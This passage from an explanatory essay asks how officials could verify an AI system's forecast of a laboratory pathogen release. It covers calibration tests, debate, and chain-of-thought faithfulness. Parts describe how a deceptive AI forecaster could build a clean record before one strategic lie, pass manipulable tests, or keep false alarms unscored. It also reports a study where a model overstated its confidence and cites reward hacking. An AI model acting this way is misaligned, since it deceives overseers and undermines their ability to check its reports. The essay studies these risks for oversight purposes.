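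The two camps disagree less once officials admit that they might be wrong about who the authority is. A reasonable estimate is then a weighted average of the two forecasts, like the one Tiwari and colleagues used. The weight on the system's 30% equals the officials' confidence that the system is better placed than the analysts on this question. Complete confidence gives an estimate of 30%, as preemption requires, while 90% confidence gives about 27% and 50% gives about 15%. Since nobody should be completely certain of an expert's superiority, the officials' own view should always get some weight, though it may be very little.

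### Can an AI be an epistemic authority?

The philosopher Rico Hauswald has argued that some AI systems could be *artificial epistemic authorities*. On his functional account, authority depends on being better placed to provide reliable knowledge, and a system might have it without holding beliefs or intending to communicate anything. The 2026 thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* criticizes this approach for revising human concepts to fit machines.

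Others reject the conclusion. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate they are. Mizrahi (2025) argues in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that language models cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility for their output. Sparrow et al. (2025) hold in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" justify belief only where people accept responsibility for them.

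These objections seem stronger against calling the system an authority than against using its forecast. Although nobody holds a barometer responsible for its readings, falling pressure is still evidence of rain. But accountability gives people a reason to be honest. An analyst who invents a threat risks losing her job, but officials cannot assume that anything similar restrains an AI.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange accepts that some AI systems may be authorities but thinks the standard objections to preemption apply more strongly to them. A system's success may lead users to assume that it has considered everything they know. It also shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them of a mistake. And if it gives no reasons, users who abandon their own reasons have none to replace them. He proposes that people defer to a proven system by default, but withhold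 or revisit that deference if any of four conditions holds.

Deference should end when a question falls outside the system's validated domain. Today's systems would fail this test in the laboratory case, because their public forecasting records do not cover hidden plots. A defender could describe the domain as "yes-or-no events within 60 days", which would include the laboratory case. Lange's rule does not settle which description is right, so officials would need evidence that skill on ordinary questions carries over to plots.

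Evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors is also a reason not to defer. If the system had given a 30% chance of a release at each of 20 other laboratories and none had happened, officials should stop trusting its 30% estimate, since a calibrated forecaster would have less than a 0.1% chance of seeing no releases. But officials will rarely have 20 comparable cases, and finding no errors in two or three would not be very reassuring.

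Disagreement from a comparably reliable authority also counts against deferring to the system. The analysts' forecast of 0.1% does not count if they are much less accurate than the system, though it might if they were as accurate about pathogens in particular. A forecast of 0.5% from an equally accurate system built by another company would clearly count. Officials should therefore ask for a second forecast before the first becomes widely known.

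The last condition is that the official has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account, such as the secret vaccine programme. Lange says the official can either ask the system for an updated assessment or weigh the new reason himself. Asking again is usually better, because the new fact might matter less than it seems to. If the forecast falls from 30% to 1% when the official adds the programme, the first forecast had not taken it into account. If it stays at 30%, the first forecast may have already included the programme, or the programme itself may be the source of the predicted danger.

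Lange calls this a total evidence view, but his rule is to defer unless one of the conditions holds, which in practice is close to preemption with exceptions. The rule also leaves open what to believe when a condition does hold. An official who doesn't defer because of a domain mismatch could go back to 0.1%, but by the weighted estimate his probability should be higher unless he thinks the forecast is worthless. Lange gives a good reason to keep people involved, which is that experts who always defer may lose the skill they would need to notice when a condition applies. He thinks few current AI systems would meet his standard for authority, although some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

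### What the possibility of dishonesty does to an alarm

None of Lange's conditions is designed to detect lies. A strategic forecaster could be accurate on every test, show no bias, and still raise one false alarm when it had something to gain. A simple calculation shows why officials should take this possibility into account even if they think it is unlikely.

Suppose they are 95% confident that the system is honest. An honest system would have a 1% chance of issuing an alarm this serious in any given 60-day period, because serious threats are rare. A deceptive one would have a 50% chance. Now imagine 10,000 such periods, each with a system drawn from this mixture:

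- In 9,500 of them the system is honest, and 1% of those produce an alarm, which makes 95 alarms.
- In the other 500 it is deceptive, and half of those produce an alarm, which makes 250.
- Of the 345 alarms, 95 are honest, or about 28%.

The alarm has therefore cut the officials' confidence in the system's honesty from 95% to about 28%. If the system is honest, they accept its 30%. If it is deceptive, assume that its forecast tells them nothing, so they go back to the analysts' 0.1%. Their estimate is then

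0.275 × 30% + 0.725 × 0.1% ≈ 8.3%.

That is less than a third of what the system reported and still 83 times the analysts' figure. The result is sensitive to the inputs:

| Confidence in honesty before the alarm | Chance of alarm if honest | Chance of alarm if deceptive | Confidence in honesty after the alarm | What the 30% forecast is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 50% | 28% | 8.3% |
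| 90% | 1% | 50% | 15% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 1% | 50% | 66% | 20.0% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 50% | 95% | 28.6% |
| 95% | 10% | 50% | 79% | 23.8% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 50% | 4% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 1% | 1% | 95% | 28.5% |

The discount depends on how much more often a deceptive system would issue the alarm than an honest one. For a routine forecast, such as a 30% chance of an interest rate cut, the two rates may be nearly equal, in which case hearing the forecast barely changes the probability that the system is deceptive. Honest systems seldom issue dramatic alarms, while a deceptive system whose goal is to get a laboratory shut has to issue one. If an honest system would raise such an alarm only once in a thousand periods, the discount reduces the forecast to just 1.2%. This is uncomfortable because officials would most want to be able to believe warnings of unprecedented threats.

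The 50% is the hardest input to estimate. In the table's last row, a patient deceiver raises alarms no more often than an honest system would, so an alarm is not evidence of deception. The officials would then discount the forecast only slightly, for the 5% chance of deception they started with. They may also be wrong to assume that a deceptive system's alarms are worthless, since it might prefer to report real threats. If a release were 5% likely even when the system was deceptive, the estimate would rise from 8.3% to about 11.9%.

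The estimate also depends on which laboratory the system names. Suppose there are 100 similar laboratories and an honest system would be equally likely to name any of them. If a deceptive system would also choose at random, the estimate remains 8.3%. But if it would single out this laboratory, perhaps because the laboratory competes with the system's developer, the chance of an alarm about this laboratory is only 0.01% from an honest system and 50% from a deceptive one. The estimate then falls to about 0.2%. The officials should therefore find out who would gain from closing the laboratory before they decide how much to believe the forecast.

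With the original inputs, the officials would have to be about 99.8% confident in the system's honesty beforehand for its forecast to justify a probability of 27%. Evidence about the system's training and incentives could help, such as Bengio and colleagues' proof about disinterested predictors, if the proof's assumptions hold. A long record of accurate forecasts would help less than it seems to, because a strategic forecaster would also have an incentive to build one.

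## How much can a calibration track record prove?

Before relying on the system, doubtful officials could track its forecasts for a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests a similar approach for advanced AI in general. A system could build a strong record on forecasts and hard problems whose answers people can later verify, and the trust it earned "could even generalise" to questions that are harder to check. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* also predicts that good records will help forecasting tools win users, but warns that a tool that wins trust early may keep it after better ones exist. Finnveden's *Project ideas* suggests starting now on any institution that people will need to trust years later, because reputations take a long time to build.

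*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving such forecasts legal force. An outside agency would run several forecasting models with access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. The models would estimate, for example, the chance of an AI-assisted biological disaster within a year of a planned product release. A high enough estimate would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in development. The models would first have to perform well against human forecasters. Because disasters are rare, these tests would mostly use related events that happen more often.

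### Calibration is not enough

Suppose ten of 10,000 laboratories will release a pathogen in the next 60 days. A forecaster who gives every laboratory a 0.1% chance is perfectly calibrated, but officials learn nothing about where to look. Another forecaster gives 30% to twenty laboratories, six of which release a pathogen, and 0.04% to the other 9,980, four of which do. This forecaster is also calibrated, and officials who check only those twenty laboratories will cover six of the ten releases.

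The difference between them is *resolution*, which is how well a forecaster separates cases that turn out differently. Tetlock names calibration and resolution as the two properties of good forecasting in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*. The Brier score combines them:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *b*(1 − *b*).

Here *b* is how often the event happens overall, and each group contains the forecasts that state the same probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and its actual frequency, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution is the squared gap between a group's actual frequency and *b*, averaged the same way. A forecaster who always states *b* has no calibration error and no resolution.

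| Forecast | Brier score | Releases at laboratories singled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for every laboratory | 0.001000 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.1% for every laboratory | 0.000999 | 0 of 10 |
| 30% for twenty, 0.04% for the rest | 0.000820 | 6 of 10 |

All three scores look very good next to the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Even the forecaster who ruled out every release scored only a millionth worse than the one who stated the base rate. A raw Brier score on rare threats is therefore nearly meaningless, and officials should ask how much a system improves on the base-rate forecast. In this example, the useful forecaster's score is 18% better than the base-rate forecaster's.

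### How many cases a rare event needs

Checking a very low forecast, such as the analysts' 0.1%, takes many cases. Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. Researchers therefore use 3/*n* as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, a shortcut that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three. To support the claim that the risk is below 0.1%, officials would need about 3,000 cases without a release, or about 4,700 cases if one release occurred.

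They could get 3,000 cases by watching 500 laboratories for a year, since each laboratory would supply about six 60-day periods. But the six periods at one laboratory would not be independent, because a safe laboratory is likely to stay safe. The result would also describe the average laboratory, while the officials want to know about a particular one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm. The same question applies here because some releases would be missed. If a release caused an outbreak that nobody traced to its source, the period would count as one without a release.

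The rule of three gives an upper limit on the probability of an event that has not yet been observed, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. Sixty periods without an event would put the upper limit at 5%, but that would be a poor reason to treat a laboratory as a 5% risk.

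High forecasts need fewer cases. Suppose the system gives a 30% chance of a release at each of twenty unconnected laboratories. If it is right, about six will have one. If the true rate is 10%, six or more will have one only about 1% of the time. But a correct forecaster is sometimes unlucky too, so officials would have to decide how many releases to require before they accept the system's figure:

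| Releases required | Chance of passing if the true rate is 30% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 89% | 13% |
| 5 or more | 76% | 4% |
| 6 or more | 58% | 1% |

Twenty alarms are much better evidence that the analysts are wrong. If their 0.1% estimate were right for every laboratory, the chance of two or more releases would be about 1 in 5,000. If officials act whenever the risk reaches 1%, they might not care whether the true figure was 10% or 30%.

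This test works only if the government leaves all twenty laboratories alone, which means letting about six releases happen if the system is right. No responsible government would do that to test the forecasts. If it seizes all twenty, it learns almost nothing about the forecasts. If it seizes only the laboratories where the alarm seems most convincing, it can score only the forecasts it doubted, and the system may look worse than it is. If it counts every seizure as an attack prevented, the system will look perfect regardless of its accuracy.

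Searching the seized laboratories would help a little. Investigators might find cultures, plans or messages, and officials could score the forecast on whether the staff were preparing a release. But an agency that has just ordered a raid has a strong motive to read ambiguous evidence as proof, so someone outside the agency should score the forecast.

A strategic forecaster could exploit the missing outcomes. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that reports how confident it is about a task to a user, who then either delegates the task or does it herself. She sees how well the agent performs only if she delegates, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence. With threat forecasts the incentive is reversed, because officials who act can't see what would have happened otherwise. A system could keep a false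 alarm off its record by making the alarm frightening enough that officials carry out a seizure.

### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

Even with unlimited data and no seizures to spoil them, a forecaster who knows nothing about the events (an "impostor") can pass many tests that look demanding.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple example of a test that an impostor can pass. The test compares the average forecast with how often the event happens. The impostor first forecasts 50%, then keeps a running total of his forecasts minus the outcomes (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). He forecasts 0% whenever the total is above zero and 100% whenever it is below. This keeps the total within 0.5 of zero, so after 1,000 days his average forecast is within 0.0005 of the actual frequency, and he passes even if every forecast after the first was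 confidently wrong.

A proper calibration test is harder to game, because it compares forecasts with outcomes separately for the days with a 10% forecast, the days with a 20% forecast and so on. An impostor with a predictable method can fail it badly. If the event happened whenever he said less than 50% and never happened otherwise, all his low forecasts would be too low and all his high ones too high. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that he can pass by adding some randomness to his forecasts. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that the same problem affects any test that ends in finite time and reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities (Pomatto 2021, *Testable forecasts*).

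Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 theorem fits a system that issues forecasts one at a time. It assumes that:

- the test has a high chance, say 95%, of passing someone who reports the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are;
- the test uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts up to that point;
- the forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose among several.

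Under these assumptions an impostor can pass with a probability as close to 95% as he likes, no matter what happens in the world. The proof borrows an idea from game theory:

1. Picture a game between the impostor and an opponent who picks the outcomes. The impostor picks a rule that gives a forecast after every possible history. He wins if the test never rejects him, and both players may choose at random.
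2. Suppose the opponent has to reveal the odds with which she will pick each sequence of outcomes. The impostor can then calculate the true probability of every event and forecast that. The test passes true probabilities 95% of the time, so he wins 95% of the time.
3. The minimax theorem says that in suitable games of this kind, where one player's gain is the other's loss, going second is no advantage. Whatever the impostor can achieve by replying to the opponent's plan, he can very nearly guarantee by committing to a random plan of his own first.
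4. So some random way of choosing forecasts passes about 95% of the time against every sequence of outcomes. The impostor has to know the test to find it, but he needs no knowledge of the events.

Most of the technical work is showing that the minimax theorem applies, and this step relies on the test ignoring predictions about later periods. The proof shows that a winning plan exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it.

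Longer records do not help. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) shows that if a real expert would always pass a test, an impostor can pass it too, even if the test waits for an infinite series of forecasts and outcomes. Shmaya did find a test that impostors cannot reliably pass, but its construction depends on the axiom of choice and gives a tester no procedure to follow. Fines do not help either. Olszewski and Sandroni show that if an honest expert would sign a contract that penalizes failure, so would an impostor who judges it by his worst case.

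### Ways around the theorems

Keeping the test secret gives some protection, because no single randomized forecasting strategy passes every test of this kind. But scoring rules are usually public, and a capable system might guess the rest of the test.

A tester can also ask for the forecaster's whole theory in advance, including forecasts for histories that may never occur, such as "If it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after." Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that tests of whole theories can screen out impostors, and Olszewski and Sandroni constructed another such test in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). No human expert could write down a forecast for every possible future. A frozen copy of an AI system comes closer, since officials could give it as many invented histories as they liked and record its forecasts. Still, these tests are designed for endless series of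 simple outcomes and are far from a practical test of the ability to spot plots.

The other ways around the problem do not guarantee that every honest expert passes. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart 2009), the tester starts with her own beliefs about how the events come about and updates them as outcomes arrive. An expert passes if the outcomes were eventually more probable under the expert's forecasts than under the tester's, and if the two sets of forecasts keep differing by enough. Without the second condition, an impostor could pass by making risky forecasts until he was ahead and then copying the tester's forecasts forever.

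The twenty alarms show how such a comparison works. As with the single laboratory, each release favours the system by 300 to 1, and each quiet laboratory favours the analysts by about 1.4 to 1. Two releases among the twenty would favour the system by about 150 to 1. A single release would favour the analysts by about 3 to 1, although it would fit neither forecast well.

Stewart proves that an impostor is certain to fail, as judged by the tester's beliefs. A true expert passes unless the tester quickly learns the right probabilities without help, in which case she hardly needs an expert. The verdict comes only in the long run, and the guarantee depends on the tester's beliefs, so officials who badly misunderstand the threat would have less reason to rely on it.

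Pomatto asks what a tester must know about the events for testing to be possible. Suppose everyone agrees that the events behave like tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Anyone who claims to know the bias has to name it, and a wrong answer will become evident over enough tosses. Pomatto's test compares the forecaster with an imaginary rival who does not know the bias at first and learns from the tosses. The forecaster passes if the observed series was more probable under his forecasts than under the rival's. For a given amount of data, some test of this type is at least as hard to manipulate as any other test that is equally fair to true experts.

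The same approach works for some more complicated processes, including those in which the next outcome depends only on the present one. It fails if the tester knows only that the truth is fairly close to some baseline model. This is a problem for threat forecasting, because a government would have to assume that plotters' methods are stable, and plotters change their methods when they learn what the police look for.

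Comparing several experts helps too, at least when one of them is informed. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed such a test in 2008. Stewart explains that an impostor struggles with it because he cannot predict what the informed expert will say, and he passes only if he happens to say something close to it. If none of the experts is informed, though, they can all be likely to pass a test that reliably passes informed experts, even without coordinating. Comparing the forecasts of two AI systems may therefore not reveal that neither knows anything about engineered pathogens.

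Accuracy comparisons still have value. Suppose half of 1,000 questions have a true probability of 90% and the other half 10%. A system that gives each question its true probability has an expected Brier score of 0.09. The expected score is 0.13 for analysts who say 70% for the first half and 30% for the second. For an impostor that cannot tell the two kinds apart, it is 0.25 at best, and randomizing only makes it worse. The theorems do not cover a rule such as "beat the analysts by 0.02", because a perfect forecaster would fail it whenever the analysts were already nearly right. Officials can accept that kind of failure. The theorems do rule out using a known test, with no assumptions about the world, to certify that the system's probabilities are the true ones.

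### From ordinary questions to catastrophes

Suppose the system has beaten the analysts fairly on 10,000 questions about elections, prices and border clashes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) deny that such a record would be much evidence of how well it can forecast an unprecedented disaster. They would not be persuaded if someone with a superb record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. Human extinction caused by AI, their main subject, seems to them just as unlike anything forecasters have been scored on.

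A track record can hide a habit of exaggerating small risks. In one thought experiment, one forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster would give a one-in-a-million danger a 1% chance, which is 10,000 times too high. Yet if the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which punishes confident misses more harshly, it would take about a hundred million.

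These numbers depend heavily on the forecasters answering different questions, which makes differences in luck much larger than the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of that noise cancels and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. If the tester uses only questions whose true probability is below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. A test of that size is large but feasible, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable". Their claim is more plausible for the smallest risks, since catching a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in a million would take about eight million shared questions on which the true risk was even lower.

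Abaluck hopes to narrow the gap between ordinary questions and disasters by using intermediate events, such as security incidents and biosecurity failures short of a disaster. For the laboratory system, these might include accidents, failed inspections and illegal purchases. A track record on such events would be much more relevant than one built on elections.

A track record of forecasting common events is more relevant to a rare event if both have the same causes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of the risk from giant asteroids, even though nobody has observed such an impact, because scientists have seen thousands of small ones and can model how frequency falls with size. No comparable law links laboratory accidents to deliberate releases. An AI system could become excellent at predicting accidents by learning which laboratories are careless, but that skill would not help it predict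 a deliberate release by someone who runs a laboratory carefully.

More forecasts on ordinary questions cannot show whether the system's skill carries over to plots. Suppose officials are certain of its skill on ordinary questions but only 50% confident that it carries over. Their weighted estimate is then about 15%, and another million election forecasts would not change it. A few dozen scored forecasts about real plots could change it a lot, but a government is unlikely to have that many.

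### Accurate until it matters

Unlike an impostor, a strategic forecaster may be skilled enough to earn an excellent record honestly before it tells its one lie. Arghal and colleagues trace this idea to a 1985 paper by the economist Joel Sobel, in which someone who expects to give advice repeatedly may be more honest at first to build credibility.

In one two-round model, the agent may be honest or may care only about its fees, and the user pays whenever she delegates, even if the agent fails. Honest reporting by the fee-seeking agent cannot be an equilibrium in either round. In the first round, if the user expected honesty, she would attribute a failure to bad luck, so the agent could overstate its confidence without hurting its reputation. In the last round, the agent has no future reputation to protect, so if the user delegates only after a confident report, every fee-seeking agent gives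 one.

Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's position and gave it the true probability that it would succeed at each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. This distortion eliminated 68% of what users could have gained from delegating, and most of that loss came from information that even a user who fully understood the agent's behaviour could not recover. The result suggests that a model given the right probability may not report it when it has an incentive to misreport. The experiment supplied that incentive, so it does not show that forecasting systems have one.

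A record can expose a careless deceiver but not a patient one. Return to the officials who are 95% confident that the system is honest, and keep the same alarm rates of 1% for an honest system and 50% for a deceptive one. Suppose nine in ten deceptive systems are careless and lie in 1% of their ordinary forecasts, and that officials catch every lie. The other one in ten never lies before the alarm. The officials' estimate then depends on the length of the clean record:

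| Clean forecasts before the alarm | Confidence in honesty before the alarm | Confidence in honesty after it | What the 30% forecast is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 28% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 97.8% | 47% | 14.1% |
| 300 | 99.2% | 72% | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 79% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 79% | 23.8% |

The first few hundred forecasts help a great deal because they weed out the careless deceivers. After about 1,000, almost none of these remain, and the value of the alarm stops rising. If every deceptive system were patient, the record would not help, and the forecast would stay at 8.3%. Even the table overstates how much the record helps, since officials can rarely prove that a single probability was a lie.

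It is hard to say how likely patient deception is in a real AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews seven studies of strategic deception and rates the overall case for it as only "weakly plausible". Several independent studies found apparent deception, but none clearly distinguished strategic reasoning from learned language patterns. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a related obstacle to building a lie detector for AI. Testing one requires examples correctly labelled as deceptive or harmless, but a model told to play a liar may only be role-playing as instructed, so its lies are hard to label.

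Another approach is to keep the system from knowing which forecasts matter, so that it cannot lie only on those. This might work if officials chose the important questions in secret. But a threat forecast becomes important when the system gives a high probability, so a deceptive system can choose when to lie. Officials could still hide which alarms they will act on, for instance by ignoring a few at random and scoring those forecasts against what happens, though some of the ignored alarms would be real.

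## Can explanations or consistency tests stand in for verification?

A track record cannot show why the system singled out this laboratory, so the officials might ask it. Under an *explanation requirement*, they would have to ask, because no forecast could justify force unless the system gave grounds that people can assess. "Grounds" could mean evidence that someone can confirm, an argument that someone can follow, or an account of the computation that produced the 30%. A system might be able to give one of these without the others.

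### What each kind of explanation would show

Suppose the system reports that a laboratory's freezer holds the pathogen, and an inspector finds it there. Assume that 80% of laboratories planning a release would have the pathogen in storage, and that 1% of harmless laboratories would too, for legitimate research. The discovery would raise the analysts' estimate of the chance that this laboratory is planning a release from 0.1% to about 7.4%, even if they thought the system was worthless or dishonest, because the new estimate would rest on what the inspector found. Explanations are therefore strongest when they point to evidence that people can confirm.

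The weakness of such evidence is that the system chooses what to disclose. Suppose there are 100 kinds of suspicious fact, all equally alarming to officials and each independently true of 1% of harmless laboratories. About 63% of harmless laboratories would have at least one. Learning that this laboratory has one would raise the analysts' estimate from 0.1% to 0.16% at most. Officials can limit the problem by having a second system look for innocent explanations, or by asking the first system what it expects to find before giving it the laboratory's files.

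An argument would connect purchases, travel and staff messages to the conclusion that a release is likely. If the officials could follow it, they would know that the conclusion is reasonable given the premises, but not whether the premises were true or whether the system had left out facts that made a release less likely.

Officials might learn from an explanation of the system's computation that the forecast rose mainly because of the staff's nationality, which would be a good reason to distrust it. But an accurate explanation could still leave them unable to tell whether a pattern in the data signals danger. A complete list of the system's arithmetic, for example, would barely help them decide.

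People can check a claim without any such account. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call this "verifiability without transparency". In their example, an AI tells an organizer that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organizer can pick one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random and check it against the records. If there is a clash, this has at least a 1/*J* chance of catching it, however clever the AI is, and further checks add to the evidence. The claim must be definitely true or false, and it must break into parts that records can settle, so the method could work for "this freezer holds the pathogen" but not for "there is a 30% chance of a release".

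### How debate could make long arguments checkable

Some arguments are too long for any official to read. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to check them. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides who won. They hoped each side would attack the worst flaw in the other's case, so the judge would have to examine only the disputed point.

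For example, the system might argue that the laboratory bought a fermenter far too big for its stated work. Its opponent replies that the fermenter went to a brewery in the same building. The system disputes this, and the judge ends up reading one delivery note. If every claim rests on two smaller ones, twenty rounds take the judge to one of about a million claims at the bottom of the argument, without having to look at the rest.

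Early results from debate were promising. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI debaters argued about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help. The debaters could quote the stories, and software marked the genuine quotations, so part of the gain probably came from facts the judges had lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested debate on more kinds of task, with AI judges. Debate beat a single AI adviser, but there was no strong evidence that it beat letting the judge answer alone.

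Two later studies tested people on subjects closer to real disputes. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known developments in science and technology. Here is how often people were right without help and then with it:

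| Subject | With a single AI adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories (2024) | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Science and technology (2026) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate helped every time. The single adviser is a weak comparison, however, because the experimenters made it argue for the wrong answer about half the time. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than chance. Carro and colleagues reached up to 65.3% by combining several people's votes and giving confident people more weight. Only 28% of judgments were made with at least 85% confidence after a debate, and 75% of those were right, which is still far below the accuracy a government would want before detaining anyone.

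A weaker AI could judge faster than a person, but the evidence for AI judges is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. Debate helped in three, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. It did not help in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it. One good critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

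Developers can also use debate to train a system. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, rewarded a model for convincing a weaker AI judge that its solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Without an opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. When a critic argued against it, accuracy peaked about two points higher and stayed there. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because in early runs it won almost every time by writing at length. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the AIs instead cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify.

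### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate relies on an honest debater to find the flaw in a bad argument. Experiments with human debaters on physics questions showed that honest debaters can fail to do this. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

They illustrate this with a huge number that mathematicians know has prime factors, although finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has none. He splits the range where the smallest factor could lie in half and asserts separately that each half contains no factor. His opponent knows that one assertion is false but cannot say which. He can likewise say that her proof must contain an error somewhere, and the two complaints may look alike to a judge.

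Random checks do not solve the problem. If the system gives a 200-step argument for its forecast and one step is wrong, a judge would have to check 190 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it. If 20 steps were wrong, 27 checks would be enough. Long reviews can also lead a judge to reject a sound argument, because AIs may answer badly and people may make mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues allow. If each check of a sound argument goes right 98% of the time, the argument passes 27 checks about 58% of the time, but passes 190 checks only about 2% of the time.

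Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw:

1. A *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. An *estimator* gives each smaller claim a probability.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim.
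4. If the prover cannot find a probability that is wrong, the estimator wins.

In the factoring example, the estimator could say that each half of the range has a 50% chance of containing no factor. The prover would have to show which figure was wrong, and he can't do that without knowing where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. (The main theorem in an earlier version had an error, which three of them found and fixed.)

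The drawback is that the estimator can also defeat some true arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their steps. An honest prover can count on winning only with a *stable* argument, whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Long chains are often unstable. If an argument has 200 independent steps, the chance that all of them hold is 82% when each is 99.9% certain, but 13% when each is 99% certain.

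The laboratory forecast could easily be unstable too. Suppose it combines 1,000 independent signals, each 0.6% more likely if a release is coming. Together they raise the probability of a release from 0.1% to about 28%. If each signal is really only 0.3% more likely, the probability rises only to about 2%. No human judge could tell a 0.6% difference from a 0.3% difference by thinking about a purchase order. The system might have learned the right figure from millions of cases and still lose the debate. An opponent can refute an argument by finding a real flaw, but an argument may survive a debate only because its flaw was hard to find, and one that loses may still be true.

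### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. One test of this is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2025, Anthropic ran this test on reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, and found that they usually didn't mention the hints that had changed their answers.

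Other studies of reasoning models are more encouraging. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three reasoning models described such hints much more reliably than ordinary models did, though the tasks were artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports that reasoning models are generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

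Researchers can instead cut the model's reasoning short, insert a mistake or replace it with filler, then see whether the answer changes (*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, 2026). If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning it wrote. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger models were less faithful on most of the tasks. According to research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026), a model can also pass faithfulness tests and still be hard to monitor because it omits important factors. Written reasoning could also become a less dependable guide if models get better at solving hard problems without it.

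Officials could run a similar test on the laboratory forecast by changing the staff's nationality in the files and asking again. If the forecast fell from 30% to 2% and the original explanation had never mentioned nationality, they would know that the explanation was incomplete. If the forecast didn't change, they would have ruled out only that one hidden factor.

Unfaithful reasons can still be useful. Barnes and Christiano note that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that differs from her own reasoning, because she relied on intuitions she cannot explain to a layperson. If the system names the freezer and officials find the pathogen there, the discovery is evidence whether or not the system used that information to make its forecast. Faithfulness matters much more if officials want to know whether the system is biased or lying.

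### Do explanations improve people's judgment?

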